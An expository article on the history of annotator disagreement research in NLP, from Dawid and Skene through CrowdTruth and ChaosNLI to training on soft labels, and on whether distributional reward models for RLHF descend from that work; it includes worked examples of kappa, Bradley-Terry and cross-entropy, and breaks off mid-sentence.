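# Annotator disagreement research and the origins of distributional reward models

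## Annotators, reward models and the question of descent

Annotator disagreement research took shape in natural language processing (NLP) from about 2015. Teams building software that learns from labeled text pay people to label it, and these annotators often disagree. One may find a comment offensive while another finds it harmless. Researchers in this area argue that many of these disagreements carry information, either about an ambiguous text or about people who hold different views, whereas most projects treated them as mistakes to clean up.

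Distributional reward models appeared later, from late 2023. A reward model is trained on human judgments to score responses to prompts, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, while a distributional one gives it a distribution of scores, so a response that some people love and others hate can get weight at both ends of the scale.

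Annotator disagreement research and distributional reward modeling appear related. Both start from people who judge the same thing differently, and both replace a single answer with a distribution. This similarity does not establish that reward modeling took the idea from NLP, and judging whether it did requires some technical background from both fields.

### From several labels to one

An annotator is a person who labels text or compares model responses. A team building software to flag offensive comments, for example, collects comments, writes guidelines that define "offensive", tests the guidelines on a small pilot batch, and then hires annotators, often crowdworkers who take small paid tasks online. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends labeling the data in batches, so that the team can check the quality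 of each batch and revise the guidelines or retrain the annotators before the next one. Several annotators usually label each comment, since any one of them may be careless or misread the instructions.

The team then has, say, five labels for a comment and wants one. Teams usually take a majority vote. If three of the five annotators chose "offensive", that becomes the gold label, the one the project treats as correct. When there is no majority, the team asks another annotator or an expert to decide, or discards the comment. Some teams require a larger majority, or pay an expert to settle every item by hand, which is slow. With any of these methods, software trained only on gold labels gets the same signal from a comment that split the annotators three to two as from one on which all five agreed.

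Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets at the main NLP venues and recorded how the creators had worked. Of the papers with labels to merge, 34% reported using a majority vote, 14% reported expert curation, and 46% did not make the method clear, so the real share of majority voting is probably higher. Only two papers used a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability and weights the votes accordingly.

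Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish disagreement caused by annotation errors, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, from human label variation, which reflects real ambiguity or differing views. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce errors but do little about two careful people who find different things offensive. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, trace part of the older attitude toward disagreement to the word "bias". If the average label counts as the truth, an annotator far from the average is statistically biased by definition. But that annotator may belong to the community a comment is aimed at and understand it better than the others do, in which case there is reason to distrust the average. Perspectivism, the position that data and models should keep annotators'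 separate judgments, grew out of such concerns.

### Cohen's kappa

Before merging labels, a careful team measures inter-annotator agreement: how often annotators give the same label to the same item. The plain percentage misleads, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

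Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of comments, and each labels half the comments "offensive" and half "harmless". By chance they would both choose "offensive" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of comments and both choose "harmless" on another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

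The same 80% agreement is worse than chance if each annotator calls only 10% of comments offensive. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. The two annotators never call the same comment offensive, so they agree only on comments that neither flagged.

There is no good rule for how high kappa should be. Klie and colleagues point out that thresholds like those in a popular 1977 scale, which labels 0.6 "moderate", have no theoretical foundation. They also warn against treating a low value as proof of bad work, since people may simply differ on the task. In their survey, 52% of the papers with human annotators reported some measure of agreement, and about half of the reported values came without interpretation.

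Kappa can also compare one annotator with the majority vote, which gives a rough idea of whom the gold label represents. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) includes this comparison for eight labeling tasks. For joy, the majority vote matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority vote. Some of those 27 may have been careless, and kappa alone can't distinguish them from people who are disgusted by different things, but a third of the pool is a lot of people to dismiss as careless.

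### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models belong to a different kind of project, training language models to answer questions and follow instructions. After its initial training, a language model continues text but does not reliably do either. It is hard to write a rule for what makes an answer good, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those preferences into a training signal. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF in three steps, and OpenAI's InstructGPT project, a forerunner of ChatGPT, illustrates each. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked with about 40 contractors on the project, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

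1. Train a language model to follow instructions by imitation. The contractors wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations.
2. Collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model was itself a language model, altered so that it output a single number.
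3. Optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers had used much the same procedure to train models to summarize Reddit posts. With InstructGPT, it also worked on general instructions. Annotators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF remains the main tool when the target is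 human preference.

### One score per response, and no annotator

Step 2 needs a link between scores, which nobody observes, and choices, which the annotators supply. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response $i$ has score $r_i$ and response $j$ has score $r_j$, the probability that an annotator prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

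The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B.

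Now let 100 annotators compare the same two responses, and let a share $p$ of them prefer A. Writing $\Delta$ for the score gap and $\sigma(\Delta)$ for the probability that the formula assigns to A, the average loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log (1 - \sigma(\Delta))$$

and this is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. So if 73 of the 100 prefer A, training on this pair pushes the gap toward 1. In one respect that is gentler than a majority vote, which would record "A is better" and forget the 27. The gap keeps the proportion.

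A reward gap captures the proportion of choices that favor A, but not the reason for it. Every annotator might lean mildly toward A and pick it 73% of the time, or 73% of annotators might always want A and the rest always want B. Both populations produce the same gap, so a chatbot that serves the second one badly 27% of the time will look the same as one that is slightly off for everybody.

The usual reading of the formula assumes the mild-leaning population. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) spells out this reading, in which each item has a true score that the evaluators do not know, and they pick the wrong item more often when the scores are close. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states the related assumption that all annotators are identical and equally noisy. A variant called CrowdBT assigns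 each annotator a reliability and gives less weight to the erratic ones. This corrects for bad annotators but does not account for two reliable ones who want different things. The single score therefore rests on much the same belief as the gold label, that there is one right answer and people judge it imperfectly.

The reward model could not distinguish the two populations even with a better formula, because its only inputs are the prompt and the response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) note in *Distributional Preference Learning* that developers pool the annotators' data anonymously. The annotator's identity is then hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model.

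Real datasets also have fewer judgments per comparison than the example with 100 annotators. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons. Their training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement on a choice between two responses is one half. At that rate, a second annotator would have chosen differently on more than a quarter of the pairs, but the dataset doesn't record most of those disagreements.

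### Two things a spread of scores can mean

When a reward model outputs a spread of scores, the spread can mean either of two things that are easy to confuse, so this repair is less straightforward than it seems.

When someone asks whether to move a parent into a care home, half the annotators may find a blunt answer refreshingly honest and half may find it cruel. An ordinary reward model will tend to give that answer a middling score, which describes almost nobody's opinion. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, uses this kind of case to argue for a distribution, which can have one peak for each group. Statisticians call this kind of spread aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more judgments of the same kind will not shrink it.

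A reward model may also be uncertain because it had too little data. If its training set contained hardly any questions about Hungarian tax law, the model's score for an answer on the subject is a guess, even if every competent annotator would agree on which answer is right. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces it.

Researchers use different tools to measure variation in human preferences and gaps in a reward model's knowledge. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), the reward model outputs a distribution of scores to capture variation in preferences. The method also trains several such models and compares their outputs; large differences suggest that the models lack the relevant knowledge. *RewardUQ* (2026) addresses only missing knowledge, using an upper and a lower bound on each score.

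The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is somewhat less clear than the definitions suggest. Aleatoric uncertainty, the spread that more data cannot remove, is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. If the reward model's inputs also identify the annotator, some of the apparent randomness may become predictable. Aleatoric uncertainty also includes annotation errors. Dorka presents his method as a remedy for both conflicting values and noisy labels, but a distribution with two peaks does not by itself show whether the smaller peak reflects a minority view or careless annotation.

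The difference determines what a developer should do next. More labels will fix ignorance about tax law, but they will not settle the care-home case, where someone has to either choose whose judgment counts or train the chatbot to avoid answers that a sizable group hates. The difference also matters for the history, because a reward model whose spread measures missing data could have come from general statistics without anyone having thought about disagreeing annotators, even if its output looks like that of a model whose spread measures disagreement.

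### What would count as evidence of descent

When researchers began to build reward models that predict a distribution of scores, how much did they take from the NLP work on annotator disagreement, and how much from elsewhere? There are at least four other possible sources. AI safety researchers had worked for years on learning goals from imperfect human feedback. Social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision, is clearly relevant to pooled judgments. The statistics of paired comparisons supplied the Bradley-Terry model and its variants. Distributional reinforcement learning had already replaced a single predicted reward with a distribution, for reasons unrelated to annotators. Several of these may have contributed, and people facing the same problem may also have found the same solution independently.

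Citations are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the easiest to over-interpret. Authors sometimes add references after finishing the work, because a reviewer asked or as a courtesy to researchers in related fields, and they can pick up an idea in conversation without citing anyone. Shared methods are stronger evidence. Dorka estimates the distribution of scores with quantile regression, which predicts chosen percentiles instead of the average that ordinary regression predicts, and cites the method's success in distributional reinforcement learning. But two fields can also share an equation because both took it from an older statistics textbook.

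Shared data is a more practical kind of evidence. Training or testing a reward model on real disagreement requires a dataset in which several people judged each item and their answers were kept separate, so it matters who made such datasets and why. Authors' careers can show whether the same people, or their supervisors and co-authors, worked in both fields. The problem that authors say they set out to solve is also evidence, though it may suggest a different origin from their methods. Dorka's stated motive is the diversity of human values, which sounds much like annotator disagreement research, while the technique has its precedents in reinforcement learning.

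To show descent, the evidence must also predate the first distributional reward models for language models, which appeared in late 2023. Barbara Plank, who introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022, co-wrote the paper by Xu and colleagues, which applies the idea directly to the preference datasets behind RLHF. The paper clearly links the two fields, but it dates from 2025, so it isn't evidence that one grew out of the other.

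## How disagreement stopped being treated only as error, 1979 to 2018

Statisticians modeled disagreement between annotators decades before NLP researchers argued that such disagreement carried information. In medicine, several observers may record the same fact about a patient and some may get it wrong, often with no way to check which ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the correct answer is unknown.

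### Dawid and Skene's single truth

In their model, every item has one true label, which nobody sees, and every annotator has a table of error probabilities. For a yes/no question, the table has four entries, which give the probability of each answer when the truth is yes and when it is no. A careful annotator who says "yes" too often therefore gets a different table from one who guesses.

If the true labels were known, anyone could fill in the tables by counting mistakes. If the tables were known, anyone could work out the probable labels. Expectation-maximization (EM) gets around this by alternating between the two:

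1. In the E-step, use the current tables to calculate how probable each label is for each item.
2. In the M-step, use those probabilities to re-estimate the tables.

The two steps repeat until the numbers settle. The vote shares make a reasonable starting point.

Suppose two annotators who are right 80% of the time say yes, and one who is right 60% of the time says no. Before anyone answers, yes and no are equally likely. The E-step multiplies the odds:

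$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 10.7$$

Odds of 10.7 to 1 are a probability of about 0.91. The M-step therefore counts the item as 0.91 of a "yes" item and 0.09 of a "no" item, and adds 0.91 of an error to the dissenter's table.

The 0.91 is the probability that yes is the one right answer, not the share of annotators who said yes, which was only two thirds. The gap between the two widens with more annotators. If 100 annotators, each right 60% of the time, split 60 to 40, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000 to 1. The method then assigns near certainty to an answer that two in five annotators rejected. In the previous section's terms, it measures epistemic uncertainty, which more labels will shrink.

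Because the method assumes a single true answer, a consistent minority view looks the same as carelessness in its error tables. The formula also assumes that annotators err independently once the truth is fixed, an assumption that fails when several of them share an outlook. The method is still in use, and the data-labeling company Toloka offers an implementation, according to its *DawidSkene* documentation.

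### Ten opinions for the price of one

Expert annotation was expensive, so NLP projects rarely had many labels per item to model. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made collecting them affordable. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels, ten per item, on five tasks that experts had already labeled.

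The non-experts' labels were good. When they rated the emotions in news headlines, the average rating from four non-experts was as good as one expert's, except for fear, where even ten fell slightly short. When they judged whether one sentence follows from another, the majority vote of ten non-experts matched the gold label 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of items. In a third task, they decided what "president" meant in 177 passages. Their majority vote differed from the gold label once, by nine votes to one, and the gold label was wrong because it classified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

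Snow and colleagues also tried weighting annotators by reliability, using the Dawid-Skene formula with error rates estimated from expert-labeled items. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on the sentence task and 3.4% on a task about the order of events. They still wanted one answer per item. But when they trained software to detect emotions, a set of non-expert labels, one per item, surprisingly produced a better system than a single expert's labels on five of seven scales. They guessed that each person has a strong bias and that a set of labels from several people dilutes it, so differences between annotators help by canceling out.

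Once ten separate judgments per item cost cents, researchers could also look at the full spread of judgments on each item. Snow and colleagues did not pursue this use of cheap labels.

### Texts with more than one reading

Some linguists already doubted that disagreement was mostly error. Poesio and Artstein (2005), in *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, asked 18 students to annotate a dialogue about moving freight by rail. The students marked what each phrase referred back to, and could mark several candidates if the text was ambiguous. At one point a speaker asks for engine E2 to go to Corning with a boxcar, and adds that while "it" is there it should pick up a tanker. Nine students marked the first "it" as ambiguous between the engine and the boxcar, six chose the engine, and three chose the boxcar.

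Stricter guidelines could force agreement here, but they would not make the sentence clearer. The speaker doesn't need it to be clearer, because the engine and the boxcar are traveling together. Poesio and Artstein distinguished explicit ambiguity, which an annotator notices and marks, from implicit ambiguity, where each annotator sees only one reading. Implicit ambiguity appears when someone compares the annotators' answers, so a project with one annotator per item can't find it.

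They also counted obvious slips and found 35 among 1,296 judgments in the first half of the dialogue, or 2.7%. They attributed the rest of the disagreement to genuine ambiguity. That probably overstates the ambiguity, because their count was subjective and would miss subtler mistakes, but carelessness clearly did not explain most of the disagreement.

De Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012), in *Did It Happen?*, studied whether readers of a news sentence believe the event it mentions happened or will happen. They took 642 sentences from FactBank, a collection that trained annotators had already labeled, and got ten new judgments for each on Mechanical Turk. The new annotators chose among seven answers, such as "certainly", "probably not" and "unknown".

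All ten annotators agreed on 26% of the sentences. On another 25%, at least two answers got three or more votes each. One sentence reported a White House promise to do "whatever is necessary" to ensure compliance with sanctions. Five annotators thought compliance would probably follow, and five thought the sentence left it unknown. De Marneffe and colleagues accepted that a lone dissenter might not have been paying attention, but found that explanation implausible for an even split.

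The comparison with FactBank also showed that strict guidelines can hide how ordinary readers interpret a text. FactBank's annotators had to ignore a source's credibility, so they labeled an event unknown if the text only attributed it to someone. Ordinary readers did not read that way. When a company said that its finance chief had resigned, all ten new annotators believed it. In the sentences where at least six of the new annotators agreed, FactBank had labeled 156 events unknown, and the new majority considered 94 of them certain.

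De Marneffe and colleagues then built a classifier to predict the split. They entered each of the ten judgments as a separate training example, so a sentence with a 7–3 split appeared seven times with one label and three times with the other. This amounts to training on soft labels, the shares of annotators who chose each label, which became a research area of its own later. To score the predictions they used Kullback-Leibler divergence:

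$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the share the classifier predicted. A perfect prediction scores 0. For one sentence, seven annotators chose "possibly" and three chose "probably". The classifier predicted 0.64 and 0.28 for these answers, which gives a divergence of 0.13. Predicting 0.94 for "certainly" and 0.01 for each of the other answers would have scored 5.76. Over 130 test sentences, the classifier averaged 0.81, compared with 1.55 for a baseline that always predicted the overall shares in the training data. The classifier did poorly on "unknown", which often depends on background knowledge that its features did not capture.

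By 2012, NLP had a model that predicted how people would divide over a text, 11 years before the first distributional reward models for language models. It was already trained on separate judgments to predict a distribution, though it predicted shares of answers about news events rather than scores for responses.

### Smaller penalties for debatable mistakes

In *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) kept a single gold label for each word but changed how much a tagger, software that marks words as nouns, verbs and so on, should learn from getting that label wrong. They had two annotators tag each of 500 tweets without guidelines. The pairs agreed on 88% of words, for a kappa of 0.84. They rarely differed on nouns, verbs or punctuation, but often did on particles and numerals. For example, "out" and "to" in "will you come out to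 the" are tagged as particles in one published Twitter dataset and as adpositions, the class that includes prepositions, in another, and linguistic theory does not settle which is right.

Another 2014 study by the same three researchers found that such patterns were consistent across kinds of text and across languages, as Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) note in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*. Disagreements caused by inattention would have been scattered more evenly.

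A tagger normally adjusts itself by the same amount after every mistake. Plank and colleagues multiplied the adjustment by

$$\gamma(\hat{y}, y) = 1 - P(\{A_1, A_2\} = \{\hat{y}, y\})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the tag the software predicted, $y$ is the gold tag, and $P$ is the estimated probability that two annotators confuse those tags. If that probability were 0.3 for particles and adpositions, mixing them up would move the tagger only 0.7 times as far as a mistake no annotator would make.

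They trained the tagger on two existing Twitter datasets and tested it on others. They also fed its tags into software for chunking (grouping words into phrases) and named-entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organizations). The tagging rows below give accuracy, and the rest give F1, which combines the share of the software's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds.

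| Task | Test data | Ordinary training (%) | Agreement-weighted (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tagging | Foster, development set | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| Tagging | Foster, test set | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Tagging | In-house tweets | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| Chunking | Ritter | 76.20 | 76.42 |
| Chunking | Foster | 68.49 | 68.97 |
| Named entities | Ritter | 78.20 | 78.30 |
| Named entities | MSM | 82.25 | 82.00 |
| Named entities | In-house tweets | 82.58 | 82.77 |

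The gains are all under one percentage point, and one result got worse. The tagging gains are at least consistent, since the weighted version also scored higher on all three test sets under two other training setups. A simpler variant, which considered only how reliably annotators used the gold tag, did much worse than ordinary training when tested on data from the same sources as the training set. It therefore seems to matter which two tags annotators confuse. The next year, Martínez Alonso, Plank and colleagues (2015) applied the approach to parsing sentence structure in *Learning to parse with IAA-weighted loss*.

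Plank and colleagues' method learns which tags are debatable, but not which annotators prefer which tags. Reidsma and op den Akker, whose 2008 work they cite, had already found that a classifier trained on one annotator's labels did much better on that annotator's labels than on anyone else's. They suggested either training only on parts of the data with high agreement, or training one classifier per annotator and having the combined system abstain when the classifiers disagreed.

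### CrowdTruth and the seven myths

The most ambitious challenge to the gold label came from Lora Aroyo of VU University Amsterdam and Chris Welty, then at IBM. They worked on relation extraction, in which software decides how a sentence connects two terms, such as a drug and a disease. The work began under a machine-reading program of DARPA, the US defense research agency. Writing the annotation guidelines could take a year, because every new disagreement led to a stricter rule. One existing set of guidelines treated the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" as evidence that Lewinsky was located in the capital.

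Aroyo and Welty (2013), in *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard*, concluded that the rules were solving an artificial problem. Readers who disagreed over a relation still understood the article. Disagreement, they proposed, was "not noise, but signal", a sign that the sentence or the relation was vague. They named their method CrowdTruth, and Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, presented it as a reply to seven myths about annotation:

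1. Each example has one correct interpretation. Annotators split between "cause" and "side effect" for a sentence about a contrast agent and a skin disease, and either reading is reasonable.
2. Disagreement is bad. A sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus produced none. One about spraying DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics ran short produced a lot, because it only hints that antibiotics treat typhus.
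3. Detailed guidelines help. They raise agreement by making people choose answers they may not believe.
4. One annotator is enough. In their experiments the spread of answers settled down at about 15 annotators per sentence.
5. Experts are better. Experts tended to mark relations they knew to be true, even when the sentence did not state them.
6. All examples are equal. Some are much clearer than others and should count for more.
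7. Labels last forever. An annotator's view of Osama bin Laden would have depended on the year. Aroyo and Welty had barely begun to investigate this one.

One explanation for disagreement has three parts, taken from a 1923 theory of meaning. A sentence may be unclear, an annotator may be careless, or the label scheme may include distinctions that language does not make. Any of these can make two people disagree about a sentence, so identifying the cause requires many annotators per sentence and many sentences per annotator.

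CrowdTruth does this by counting. Each annotator's answer becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every relation chosen, and adding up the rows gives a vector for the sentence. The score for relation $r$ is the cosine between that vector and one in which every vote went to $r$:

$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{v_r}{\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

One sentence in their data got 13 votes for "symptom" and none for anything else, so "symptom" scores 1. Another got four votes for "cause", three for "associated with" and four for "other", so "cause" scores 4 / √(16 + 9 + 16), or about 0.62, and "associated with" scores 0.47. A sentence's clarity is its highest score.

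Aroyo and Welty loosely treated the score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation. The scores rank sentences by clarity well enough, but they don't form a distribution over answers. The three scores in that example add up to about 1.7, whereas the vote shares of 36%, 27% and 36% add up to 1, apart from rounding.

Aroyo and Welty also scored annotators, measuring how closely each person's answers matched everyone else's on the same sentences and how often that person agreed with each other annotator. They dropped the least clear sentences before calculating these scores, so that annotators would not score badly just because they had been given unclear sentences. They reported that the measures were more than 90% effective at finding low-quality annotators. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) revised the calculation so that the scores for annotators, sentences and labels depend on one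 another. This reduces the effect of careless annotators on sentence scores and of ambiguous sentences on annotator scores. Dawid and Skene had used a similar mutual dependence to find a single true label for each item.

### The medical results

The case against experts was somewhat weaker than Aroyo and Welty made it sound. Across 12 medical relations, the crowd's average accuracy was 0.81 and the experts' was 0.79. The crowd's lead depends on one relation, "associated with", where the crowd scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. Without it, the experts lead 0.84 to 0.80. But the experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, which makes their labels a poor basis for a gold standard whichever group is more accurate.

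Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty tested the method on a larger scale, with 3,984 sentences from medical abstracts and two relations, "cause" and "treat". Fifteen crowd annotators labeled each sentence, for a total of $0.66 per sentence. For 975 of the sentences, they also paid $2.00 each for one expert label from medical students who had just taken their licensing exam. Classifiers trained on the crowd's labels performed as well as those trained on the experts' labels, at about a third of the price, and better than those trained on automatic labels, which assume that any sentence mentioning a drug and a disease it treats expresses that relation. The result supports using many cheap judgments, but it is weaker evidence about the value of expertise because it compares 15 crowd annotators with one medical student per sentence.

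That training made limited use of disagreement. The classifier needed a yes or no for every sentence, so Dumitrache and colleagues set a cutoff on the relation score and gave ambiguous sentences less weight. Plank and colleagues had also made their tagger learn less from contested items, whereas de Marneffe and colleagues had trained their software to reproduce the disagreement.

### Better data, not people's values

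These researchers valued disagreement mainly because it would improve their data and software. Poesio and Artstein hoped to identify ambiguous expressions, and Plank and colleagues wanted better taggers. Aroyo and Welty said in 2013 that their ultimate aim was annotated data for training and evaluating relation extraction. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) still introduced the problem as a bottleneck in gathering ground truth. Annotators disagreed about pronouns, parts of speech and medical terms, where their views of what is good or fair hardly matter.

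*Truth Is a Lie* comes closest to the later concern with values because it argues that interpretation is subjective and that a crowd shows the range of reasonable readings. But it still treated annotators as low quality if they kept disagreeing with the crowd and agreed with no one else. The pairwise agreement scores could have revealed groups of like-minded people, but Aroyo and Welty used them to decide whose labels to distrust.

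## Training on distributions of labels, 2019 to 2026

CrowdTruth used about 15 annotators per sentence. From 2019, researchers paid for 50 or 100 judgments of the same item, enough to check whether a different group of annotators would split the same way. They also began to train models on these splits.

### One noisy crowd or two camps

In natural language inference (NLI), an annotator or a model reads one sentence and decides whether a second is true, false or undetermined. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 annotators. The annotators answered on a slider that ran from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable annotators and those with too few usable answers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with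 an average of 39 judgments each. They rescaled each annotator's answers because some people push sliders to the ends and others stay near the middle.

If disagreement is noise around one right answer, the judgments of a pair should form a single bell curve, wide for hard pairs and narrow for easy ones. If the annotators form two camps, there should be two humps. The test had three steps:

1. Set aside ten judgments for each pair.
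2. Fit two models to the remaining judgments. One is a single bell curve, and the other is a mixture of as many bell curves as the data seem to need.
3. Check which model gives the ten unseen judgments the higher probability.

The third step guards against mistaking a chance split in the first batch of answers for a real one. A single curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen judgments better. In one pair, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something means hitting it forcefully.

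The slider made these camps visible. Plain true-or-false votes would have hidden them, just as a Bradley-Terry score gap does.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagreed only because isolated sentences lack context, by collecting judgments on single words, sentences and whole paragraphs. The variance of the answers rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase, but it should widen one hump rather than create a second, and the mixture's advantage over the single curve also grew, from 0.11 for words to about 0.2 for sentences and paragraphs.

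Standard classifiers output a probability for each label, but without special training, these probabilities did not capture the disagreement among annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested BERT, a widely used language model from Google, only on pairs where it got the majority answer right. The gap between its probabilities and the human answers was 0.37, compared with about 0.03 expected from random variation alone.

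### A hundred judgments per item

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 judgments for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items came from two standard NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and the five original annotators had split three to two on each of them. The rest came from αNLI, in which annotators choose the likelier explanation of how a short story got from its beginning to its end.

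Researchers who study disagreement can't use it to identify careless annotators. Nie and colleagues instead used test items on which more than 95% of 50 people had agreed. They mixed these with the real items and blocked anyone whose accuracy on the test items fell below 75%. Annotators with unusual views on contested items could therefore stay, whereas CrowdTruth's scoring was more likely to exclude them.

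With 100 judgments per item, the majority answer changed for 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items. The SNLI and MNLI figures would be much lower for a random sample, because Nie and colleagues chose items with the closest votes. Some changes exposed a bad gold label. For example, three of the five original annotators had accepted that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators called it undetermined. Other items stayed contested, such as one where exactly half of the new annotators thought a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

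For 200 items from each of the three sources, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 judgments per item from different people. They compared the two groups using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is based on Kullback-Leibler divergence and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The groups were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart, so the splits are a stable property of the items, at least among people recruited in the same way.

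The models of the time were much further from the human distributions. The best scored a little over 0.2 on SNLI and αNLI, and on MNLI none of the nine models beat a baseline that gave all three answers equal probability. Larger models were usually better at predicting the majority label but not the split. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest accuracy on SNLI and MNLI but the best Kullback-Leibler scores, probably because it was less confident. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least, so many of the remaining "errors" on these benchmarks were on items where people disagreed.

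### Cross-entropy against the vote shares

The clearest early test of training on such splits used images. CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs, 32 pixels on each side, in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 people label the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. Every photo has a right answer, and people disagree because the pictures are blurry, not because their values differ.

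Suppose 60% of annotators call a photo a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a frog. Training on this soft label uses the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives it. If the classifier predicts 90% cat, 5% dog and 5% frog, the loss is

$$-(0.6 \log 0.9 + 0.3 \log 0.05 + 0.1 \log 0.05) \approx 0.06 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.26$$

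With only the gold label "cat", the loss would be −log 0.9, or 0.11. The two losses reward different behavior:

| Prediction (cat/dog/frog, %) | Loss with gold label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---:|---:|
| 33/33/33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 60/30/10 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 90/5/5 | 0.11 | 1.26 |
| 98/1/1 | 0.02 | 1.85 |

Training on the gold label pushes the classifier toward certainty, even where the annotators disagreed, while the soft-label loss increases if the classifier is more certain than the votes warrant. The soft-label loss is smallest when the prediction equals the vote shares. This minimum is 0.90 rather than zero because nobody can predict exactly which answer the next annotator will give. The excess over 0.90 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the vote shares and the prediction.

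The same target results from skipping the shares and training on every vote separately. With ten annotators, the average loss over their votes is

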